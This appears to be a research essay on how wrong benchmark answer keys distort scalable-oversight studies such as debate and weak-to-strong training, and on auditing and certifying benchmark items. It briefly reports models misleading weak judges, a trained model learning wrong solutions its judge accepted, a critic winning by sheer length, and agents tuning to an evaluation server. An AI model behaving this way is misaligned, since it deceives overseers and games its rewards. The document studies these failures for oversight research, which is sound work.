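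In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including GPQA. They used 128 questions from each and treated the benchmarks' recorded answers as correct. Debate did better than consultancy throughout. But when the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate over answering directly. Some of the recorded answers are wrong, so these results could understate a real gain.

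### How a gain of 10 points becomes 7

Suppose each question has two options and the key is wrong on a share *e* of them, independently of the judge's answers. A judge with true accuracy *A* matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

*M* = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*A*

If debate raises the judge's true accuracy from 60% to 70% and the key's error rate *e* is 0.15, the measured accuracy rises from 57% to 64%. The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so 10 points become 7. The error rate counts twice because, when the key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong and an incorrect one is marked right. If the questions ask for typed answers, a mistaken judge will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, so the factor is closer to 1 − *e* and the measured gain is closer to 8.5 points.

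Kenton and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into two-option ones by pairing the keyed answer with a random alternative. If a four-option question has a wrong key, there is only a one-in-three chance that the alternative is the true answer. Otherwise the judge must choose between two wrong answers, and better help on average doesn't change the score. If a fraction *e* of the keys is wrong, the measured gain is therefore the true gain multiplied by 1 − 4*e*/3. With 15% of keys wrong, a gain of 10 points appears as 8.

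A smaller measured gain is also harder to distinguish from chance. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a 7-point gain takes about twice as many questions as detecting a 10-point gain. Independent errors in the key therefore make a small study more likely to miss a useful method. But they can't explain every disappointing result, because the key to a two-option test would have to be wrong on 40% of questions to make a 10-point gain look like a 2-point gain.

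If researchers know *e*, they can divide the measured gain by 1 − 2*e* to recover the true gain, but only if the errors are independent of the judge's answers. As *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) explains, the error rate in recorded answers may depend on the question or on who supplied the answer.

### When the judge and the key share a misconception

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 two-option questions. The key is right on 850 of them, and a judge working alone answers 60% of those correctly. The key is wrong on the other 150 because the question's author recorded a popular misconception as the answer, and the judge shares that misconception 80% of the time.

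Method A raises the judge's accuracy on the sound questions to 70%, and the judge answers 60% of the misconception questions correctly. Method B raises accuracy on the sound questions to only 66%, and the judge gives the misconception as its answer to 94% of the misconception questions.

| | Sound questions matched | Misconceptions matched | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
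| Judge alone | 510 | 120 | 63.0% | 54.0% |
| Method A | 595 | 60 | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Method B | 561 | 141 | 70.2% | 57.0% |

Method A raises the judge's true accuracy by 14.5 points but its measured accuracy by only 2.5. Method B raises true accuracy by 3 points and measured accuracy by 7.2, so a researcher who trusts the key will choose the worse method. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident in that choice. If Method A led the judge to the truth on 90% of the misconception questions, the judge's measured accuracy would fall to 61%, and debate would seem to do harm.

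This is probably a minor problem when ordinary people judge GPQA questions, because few of them have prior opinions about topics such as Kraus operators. It is a greater risk with AI judges, which were trained on many of the same textbooks that the question writers learned from. It also matters for TruthfulQA, another of the nine tasks, which consists of questions about things people commonly get wrong.

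*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes debates about COVID-19 and climate change before judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. For many such claims, the best available key is the scientific consensus, which on climate change rests on very strong evidence. But in a similar experiment on stomach ulcers in 1980, a judge persuaded that bacteria cause them would have been marked wrong under the consensus of the time.

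### When the model only seems to be wrong

The most important test of an oversight method is whether the judge notices when the stronger model is wrong. Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the stronger model, called the consultant, argue for whichever answer it chose, and the judges were about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the consultant's choice, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

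As models improve, errors in the answer key make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 two-option questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. A model that is right on 98% of both the sound and the miskeyed questions would make 19 real mistakes on the 950 sound ones. It would also answer 49 of the miskeyed ones correctly and be marked wrong each time. So 49 of its 68 apparent mistakes, or 72%, would be correct answers.

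Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the model's true answers and 30% of its false ones. On the 68 questions, the judge will accept about 50 of the model's answers, so the model will appear to have misled the judge 73% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. A 5% error rate in the key hardly affects the model's overall score, but here it more than doubles the judge's apparent failure rate.

### Experiments with other kinds of truth

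In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for tasks with better keys because most available benchmarks were saturated or noisily labelled. They chose 976 programming problems, which a computer checks by running test cases, and 120 visual puzzles, where the answer must match a hidden grid exactly. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

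Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no clear difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. The keys hardly depend on human opinion, but test cases can miss bugs, and a critic that finds a missed bug will be marked wrong.

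Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who started with false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and ran experiments with 507 people. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy did not improve it. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

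These results are encouraging because they suggest that debate can correct a human judge's misconception, but they rely on the researchers' own key. Some of the facts are easy to check, such as whether supersonic airliners ever carried paying passengers, but an error in a general belief could affect all ten pairs of statements on the same topic.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating, and the judge checks the result. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' scores by 6.3 points on average but lowered stronger judges' scores by about 3 points. Independent errors in the answer key would shrink these differences without reversing them. A misconception shared by the consultants and the question writer could reverse them, because the consultants would quickly agree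 on the wrong answer and a judge who accepted it would be marked correct.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. It measures ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, based on four games in which one side tries to thwart the other's oversight. It estimates that an overseer 400 points weaker than the model would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other games. If each debate has only two possible answers, debate's higher rate is less impressive, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

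The debate results relied on TruthfulQA's recorded answers, and errors in such a key can distort a scaling law. An Elo lead equals 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of winning. If the key is wrong on 10% of two-option questions, a perfect judge wins only 90% of the time, which limits its lead to 382 points. Researchers might conclude that extra intelligence had stopped helping the judge, when errors in the key had limited its score.

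### Training strong models on weak labels

Researchers can also use a weak supervisor's judgments to train a stronger model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted, so its accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak. The researchers had to limit how much the critic wrote, because in early trials it won almost every time by writing at length.

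The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training directly on the reference answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The debate training didn't use the reference answers, which served only to measure the results. Because the reference answers cover only final answers, they can't show whether the model's reasoning became more honest.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had introduced this measure to study whether a strong model can learn more from a weak one than the weak one knows. They first train a small model on a benchmark's recorded answers and have it label new questions. They then train a large model on those labels, and a second copy on the recorded answers for comparison. The performance gap recovered is

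(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on the key − weak supervisor)

When a model of about GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4 on 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4, the student, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on the true labels. With the smallest supervisors, it recovered about a quarter, and adding a training term that rewards the student's confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The key for that task records what people preferred, so a student with better judgment than those people would lose points. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students in the early research consistently trailed models trained on the true labels.

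Independent errors in a two-option key barely affect this ratio, since they shrink the top and the bottom by the same factor. Systematic errors do affect it, because the weak supervisor and the comparison model both learn them from the key. Suppose a tenth of the keys record a misconception:

| | Correct on sound questions | Misconceptions matched | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
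| Weak supervisor | 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Student | 85% | 40% | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on the key | 95% | 80% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

The student appears to recover 45% of the gap but actually recovers 77%. It loses credit for correcting its teacher's systematic errors, which is what the method is meant to achieve.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers gave the same problem to AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset in seven days, and that Claude agents reached 97% after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents could send their attempts to an evaluation server, and that the improvement vanished in production. Anyone who can score hundreds of ideas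 against a key may end up with a method that suits that dataset and its errors. If people had to supervise a model on questions with no known answers, such a server would have nothing to compare the attempts with.

### Why known answers may be a poor guide to unknown ones

All these experiments use questions whose answers somebody already knows. Oversight is most needed for questions whose answers nobody knows, because with a reliable key we could train and test the model directly. Even if the key is perfect and a method works on 1,000 questions that experts can answer, we still have to infer that it will work on the ones they can't.

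There are reasons to doubt that inference. A question usually gets a reliable key because someone found an argument or an experiment that convinced other experts. A debater defending the correct answer can use that argument, and has probably read it in training. On an open question, there may be no argument for the correct answer that the judge can follow, and a simple, attractive one for the wrong answer. Burns and colleagues raise a related concern about their own method. Today's models have read a great deal of human-level work, so the knowledge elicited in the experiments may be easier to elicit than superhuman knowledge would be.

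Cleaning the key can make this problem worse. Khan and colleagues got reliable answers by keeping only questions on which every careful reader agreed. If a developer of science questions applied the same rule, most of the remaining questions would have correct answers that are easy to demonstrate to an expert, and we would expect debate to work best on those questions.

#### Hidden answers and wider gaps

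Researchers can write new questions, hide the answers from everyone developing the method, and score the method once. A good result would show that the method works without feedback from the key. Bowman and colleagues' first experiment did not show this, though they say the goal is a technique that succeeds on the first attempt.

Researchers can also vary the gap between judge and model to see whether the judge's accuracy falls as the gap widens. If accuracy held up across many gaps, that would be a reason to expect it to hold at slightly wider ones. But researchers can still test this only up to the limit of what the experts know, and the trend could change beyond it.

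#### Planted errors

A researcher who inserts a mistake into correct work knows the mistake is there without asking an expert. Engels and colleagues had models hide faults in programs, then confirmed that each program still passed the original tests but gave a wrong output on a chosen input.

Planted errors show how often a reviewer finds mistakes of the planted kind. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a long technical report, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 genuine ones. The report contained about 40 genuine errors if both kinds were equally likely to be found, but about 80 if genuine errors were half as likely to be found. Planted errors are probably easier to find on average, because somebody had to think of them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were often obvious to humans.

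#### Tasks that a computer can check

Formal proofs, such as GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distinct sums, can give researchers the answer to a question that no expert could settle. Before revealing such a result, they could ask a judge to read a debate about whether the conjecture is true. This would test oversight beyond existing human knowledge, which sandwiching can't do.

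The test would still be on mathematics, where a long argument breaks down into steps that are each right or wrong. A debate about whether a new drug is safe enough to sell has no such structure. Elasky and colleagues say their experiments don't show that their findings carry over to less checkable fields, and they call this a hypothesis.

#### Answers that arrive later

A judge could read a debate about an unfinished experiment, record a verdict and wait for the result. This would test oversight on a question that no expert can answer yet.

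None of the experiments described here used answers of this kind, probably because such answers are slow to collect. Researchers would also have to choose questions that will be settled soon, which excludes many of the decisions people will want an AI's advice on.

#### Mathematical guarantees for debate

A theorem can cover questions that nobody has answered. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a proof by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018. They showed that if the debaters play optimally, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation takes an astronomically long time.

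The proof treats a debate as a game. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win in a chess position within 40 moves. That debater plays White and the other plays Black, so the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see who has won, without examining every possible continuation, which would be impossible. White always has a good enough reply if the claim is true, and Black can prevent the win if it is false. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that it can be enough for the judge to inspect very little of the transcript.

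The guarantee assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Real models must learn to debate from the judge's verdicts, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any theory of oversight should therefore centre on learning. A model may know that a claim is false and still be unable to find the flawed step in a long argument for it. Later versions of debate try to address this, but their guarantees hold only under further conditions.

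The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the final check right. That is easy when the judge only has to recognise checkmate. In a debate about medicine or law, the final check might be whether a study supports a claim, and a judge who consistently gets such checks wrong could reward the dishonest debater. Researchers would need a set of such checks with reliable answers to find out how often this happens.

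## Which of these practices could AI benchmarks adopt?

Benchmark developers can adopt most of the checks that exam boards and laboratories use, because these checks need only a few experts and good records. The main exception is pretesting, which needs a large group of test-takers that includes people who know the answer.

### Practices that transfer

Developers can recruit a few outsiders so that the people who write the questions don't also review them. *HEART-Bench* (2026) describes such a review of 176 multiple-choice questions about how particular characters would act. The four reviewers were experts who had not helped build the benchmark. Three answered the questions without seeing the key, and the fourth settled the 19 on which those three disagreed.

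A benchmark that covers a whole science also needs experts in each subfield. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) matched questions from six physics benchmarks to physicists who worked on the topic. One question from the CritPt benchmark asked for the energy of a model magnet but left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. A specialist in magnetism would probably notice the omission, but an astrophysicist might not.

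Writing out the justification for each answer can expose errors before anyone reviews it. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions. Contributors first entered a question and its answer, and later had to write out a full solution. In several cases, contributors found a mistake while writing the solution and corrected their answer.

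The Leipzig contributors could also see and discuss each other's questions, which exposed more errors. An AI review then flagged 16 possible problems, after which the authors revised 12 questions and the group removed three. Later test runs led authors to correct four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. But a challenge procedure works better if someone other than the author decides, since authors may defend their own answers, as Korea's exam body did over its biology question.

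Each corrected answer key needs a version number so that readers know which key a score is based on. Epoch AI gave FrontierMath a new version number when it fixed three problems in January 2026, and it still publishes the results from before the large June correction on a separate page.

Corrections also need review. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), AI models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA to remove flaws in their wording. An automatic check found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. These were mostly item-writing faults, and no expert confirmed them, so the figures don't measure how often a repair produces a wrong key. They still support the medical examiners' rule that even a slightly edited item must be pretested again.

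### Why pretesting comes late

Pretesting items on AI models instead of candidates can identify faulty items quite accurately. Of the items Land and Bikel flagged this way, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

A new frontier benchmark, however, often has questions that no model can answer. In May 2026, ten models all failed 41 of the Leipzig questions. By the end of September, after more attempts and a new generation of models, only one question remained unsolved. A frontier benchmark can therefore have something like a pretest, but only after models have nearly mastered it. Developers should plan a second review for that point, when the models' answers are most useful for finding errors and the remaining errors most affect how people interpret the top scores.

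### A certificate for one item

A laboratory's certificate lists a value, its uncertainty and the evidence for it. A certificate for a benchmark item could similarly list, in a few lines, the grounds for the answer (a proof, an experiment, two independent derivations or expert agreement), who checked it and how, any remaining doubt, and a date for the next review.

Zhai and colleagues already publish part of this for Humanity's Last Exam. They label each item verified, revised or uncertain, record what they changed, and state what kind of specialist could resolve each uncertain item.

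An item in PHYBench, a public set of 500 physics problems, shows what a full certificate might contain. Three identical balls lie on a smooth surface, each touching the other two, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball sits on top. Each ball weighs *P*, and the task is to find the tension *T* in the rope. The key is √6*P*/18, or about 0.136*P*.

One derivation balances the forces. The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the top ball pushes on each lower ball with a force of *P*/√6, which has a horizontal component of *P*/(3√2). The rope leaves each lower ball in two directions 60° apart and pulls it inwards with a force of √3*T*. Setting this pull equal to the horizontal component gives *T* = *P*/(3√6), which equals √6*P*/18.

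A second derivation uses energy. Let *d* be the distance between the lower centres and *h* the height of the top centre above them. If *d* grows by a tiny amount *δ*, the rope stretches by 3*δ* and the top ball sinks by *dδ*/(3*h*). The energy the top ball loses must equal the work done on the rope, so 3*Tδ* = *Pdδ*/(3*h*), and *T* = *Pd*/(9*h*). When the balls touch, *d*/*h* is √(3/2), so *T* is again 0.136*P*.

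Both derivations assume that the lower balls don't press against each other. If someone had tied the rope tightly before adding the fourth ball, these balls could be pressing hard against each other, and the tension could be higher. The question doesn't rule this out, although most physics students would assume a rope with no initial tension.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Recorded answer | √6*P*/18, or any equal expression |
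| Grounds | Two derivations, from forces and from energy |
| Checked by | A physicist in the audit by Ansari and colleagues, who could see the key |
| Other evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol gave an equal answer |
| Remaining doubt | The question should say that the rope had no tension before the fourth ball was added |
| Date | September 2026 |
| Next review | If the wording changes or someone objects |

The words "any equal expression" matter because PHYBench's scoring program gave GPT-5.6 Sol no credit for writing the answer as *P*/(3√6). This certificate needs no expiry date, since the mechanics won't change. A certificate for the Humanity's Last Exam question about opened ampules would need one, because the answer depends on the current edition of a book of drug standards.

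A benchmark needs to record doubts about an item even when a computer can check its solutions. Epoch AI warned in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* that its staff were not experts in Lean, so the formal versions of 18 conjectures might contain errors.

### Auditing a key with a random sample

A developer who can't certify every item can estimate the key error rate from a random sample. If a share *e* of the items have key errors, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen items is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the error rate when a sample has no errors. If reviewers find no errors in 100 items, the error rate is probably below 3%. Finding none in 300 items lowers the bound to 1%.

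To show with 95% confidence that no more than one of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is faulty, reviewers would have to check 154 and find no errors, so they might as well check them all.

A small sample leaves a wide range of possible error rates. Reviewers found two wrong answers in 35 FrontierMath problems, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 19%. If the true rate were 0.7%, they would find two or more wrong answers only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 19%, they would find two or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

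The sample also has to be random. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks that flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. An AI verifier with access to authoritative sources then judged 238 of 998 flagged keys (23.8%) to be wrong. That percentage isn't the benchmarks' overall error rate, because the audit selected these questions for looking suspicious.

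#### Errors that the reviewers miss

A larger sample doesn't correct for errors that reviewers fail to recognise. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's items are faulty, but reviewers notice only half of the faults. In a random sample of 300 items, they will find about 30 and report a rate of 10%, with a range of about 7% to 14%. If they check 3,000 items, the range narrows to about 9% to 11%, which still excludes the true rate of 20%. If reviewers notice a share *s* of the faults and find none in *n* items, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/(*ns*), not 3/*n*.

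The first reviewers of FrontierMath probably missed some errors. Epoch AI originally estimated an error rate of 7%, and the early review of 35 problems found at most eight faulty ones, even counting missing assumptions. The later correction found errors in 42% of problems. If that was the true rate, reviewers who caught every error would find eight or fewer faulty problems in a sample of 35 only about one time in 70. The two reviews may also have defined an error differently.

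The HEART-Bench review has a related weakness, because the fourth expert, who judged the 19 disputed questions, could see the existing key. This expert approved the key on all 19, so the review found no errors in 176 items, which gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the error rate. If all 19 objections had been right, the error rate would have been 10.8%, so the result depends heavily on one person's judgment. Developers can test reviewers by planting known errors, and can have some items solved again by a different method.

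### What certification would cost

GPQA's total cost works out at roughly $270 for each of its 448 questions or $600 for each question in Diamond. A minimal certificate would require two new experts to solve the item without seeing the key. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, and with rough guesses for the time each expert needs, the costs would be:

| Benchmark | Items | Hours per expert | Cost per item | Total |
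|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1 | $200 | About $40,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 2 | $400 | $1 million |
| FrontierMath | 338 | 16 | $3,200 | About $1.1 million |

These totals leave out recruitment and adjudication, and leading specialists may charge more, but the Leipzig contributors worked without pay. The totals are also modest compared with what some evaluations cost to run. For example, GPT-6 Astra's attempts at 68 Erdős problems cost $220,000, which would pay for about 69 FrontierMath certificates.

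Reviewing answer keys takes the right experts as well as money. Ansari and colleagues had dozens of physicists but could review only 56 of the 70 CritPt questions, partly because they couldn't find enough experts in the right subfields.

The First Proof project shows how much expert time a rigorous review takes. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 referees met for two days to judge AI solutions to ten problems. At $100 an hour and eight hours a day, their time would have cost $48,000, or $4,800 per problem. Yet the human solution to each problem had only one referee, whom the problem's author had suggested.

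#### Fewer questions or more errors?

With a fixed budget, a developer can write many lightly checked questions or a few certified ones. Suppose the choice is between 1,000 questions with 10% wrong keys and 250 questions with 2%, and models rarely match a wrong key. Wrong keys shrink the gap between two models to 90% of its true size on the large benchmark and to 98% on the small one. But random variation in the scores is twice as large on the small benchmark, because it has a quarter as many questions. Relative to that variation, the gap is almost twice as large on the large benchmark, so the large benchmark shows more reliably which model is better.

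A perfect model would score 98% on the small benchmark but only 90% on the large one, so the small one is a better measure of how good a model is. Certification is most worthwhile for claims about absolute ability, such as the claim that a model answers more accurately than experts.

#### Secret keys

Developers often keep answers private so that models can't learn them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the key. Ansari and colleagues had no access to CritPt's official answers, so they derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against their answers on the 56 questions they reviewed, before they repaired any wording. Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% on all 70 questions.

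The 14 missing questions can't explain this difference, because the model would have scored 66% overall even if it had failed all of them. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the answers were produced and scored, but without the official answers and the result for each question, they can't separate the effects of the key, the scoring program and the tools the model used.

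A developer could publish certificates for secret items without revealing the questions, or give outside auditors confidential access. It could also release old items when it replaces them, so that others could check its work later. Public bodies might help too. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process images and text. An organisation that holds the questions for such tests could also audit the answers.

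### What existing standards require

Several groups have published advice on benchmark quality, but it deals more with how tests are designed, run and reported than with whether the recorded answers are right. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, each worth up to 15 points. GPQA averaged 11.0 and MMLU, the older collection of exam questions, averaged 5.5. The criteria include expert involvement and a channel for users to report problems. However, none of the 14 design criteria measures how often a benchmark's answers are correct, so a benchmark with a poor key could still do well on all of them. Reuel and colleagues also recommend version numbering but did not score it.

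*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) comes closer to requiring certification. It reviews 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts and makes eight recommendations, one of which includes verifying the quality of every item. This matters because 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones and may have inherited their errors. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

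NIST, the US standards institute that certifies serum and steel, also works on AI evaluation. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft guide from January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. NIST released a second draft in August, on how organisations can build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). It has also outlined a broader document on AI testing that should fit with current and future ISO standards.

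Another NIST report offers a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of benchmark scores and illustrates it with GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. Better error bars are useful, but they don't reveal errors in the answer key. If an error in the key causes the same correct answer to be marked wrong in every run, it lowers the score without making it vary more.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most detailed international advice. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The document advises evaluators to number their versions and, "where possible, manually inspect test items", but doesn't say how many items to inspect or who should do it. It is meant for people who use existing benchmarks and explicitly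 leaves out how to build one, so it offers little help to people who write answer keys.

### Do benchmarks last long enough?

A licensing board can use an exam question for years, but a benchmark may be useful for only a few months. The best single-run score on the Leipzig questions rose from 44 to 91 between May and September 2026, although the later models could also search the web and run code. A developer might reasonably doubt that it is worth spending a year certifying questions that models will master before the work is finished.

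This is a good argument against certifying every item before release, but basic checks can be quick. The Leipzig group began collecting questions in April and published a reviewed set in June. A random audit of 100 items needs only a few experts per subject and can run while people are using the benchmark.

Developers also need a sound answer key to tell whether a benchmark is saturated. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61%, which seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. Experts reviewed every question, repaired 29 and removed one, and the score rose to 87%. Without that review, developers might have spent months trying to improve a model's physics when the main problem was the benchmark.

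Certified questions also remain useful after the best models can answer them reliably. Tests of scalable oversight, for example, only need questions that are too hard for the judge.
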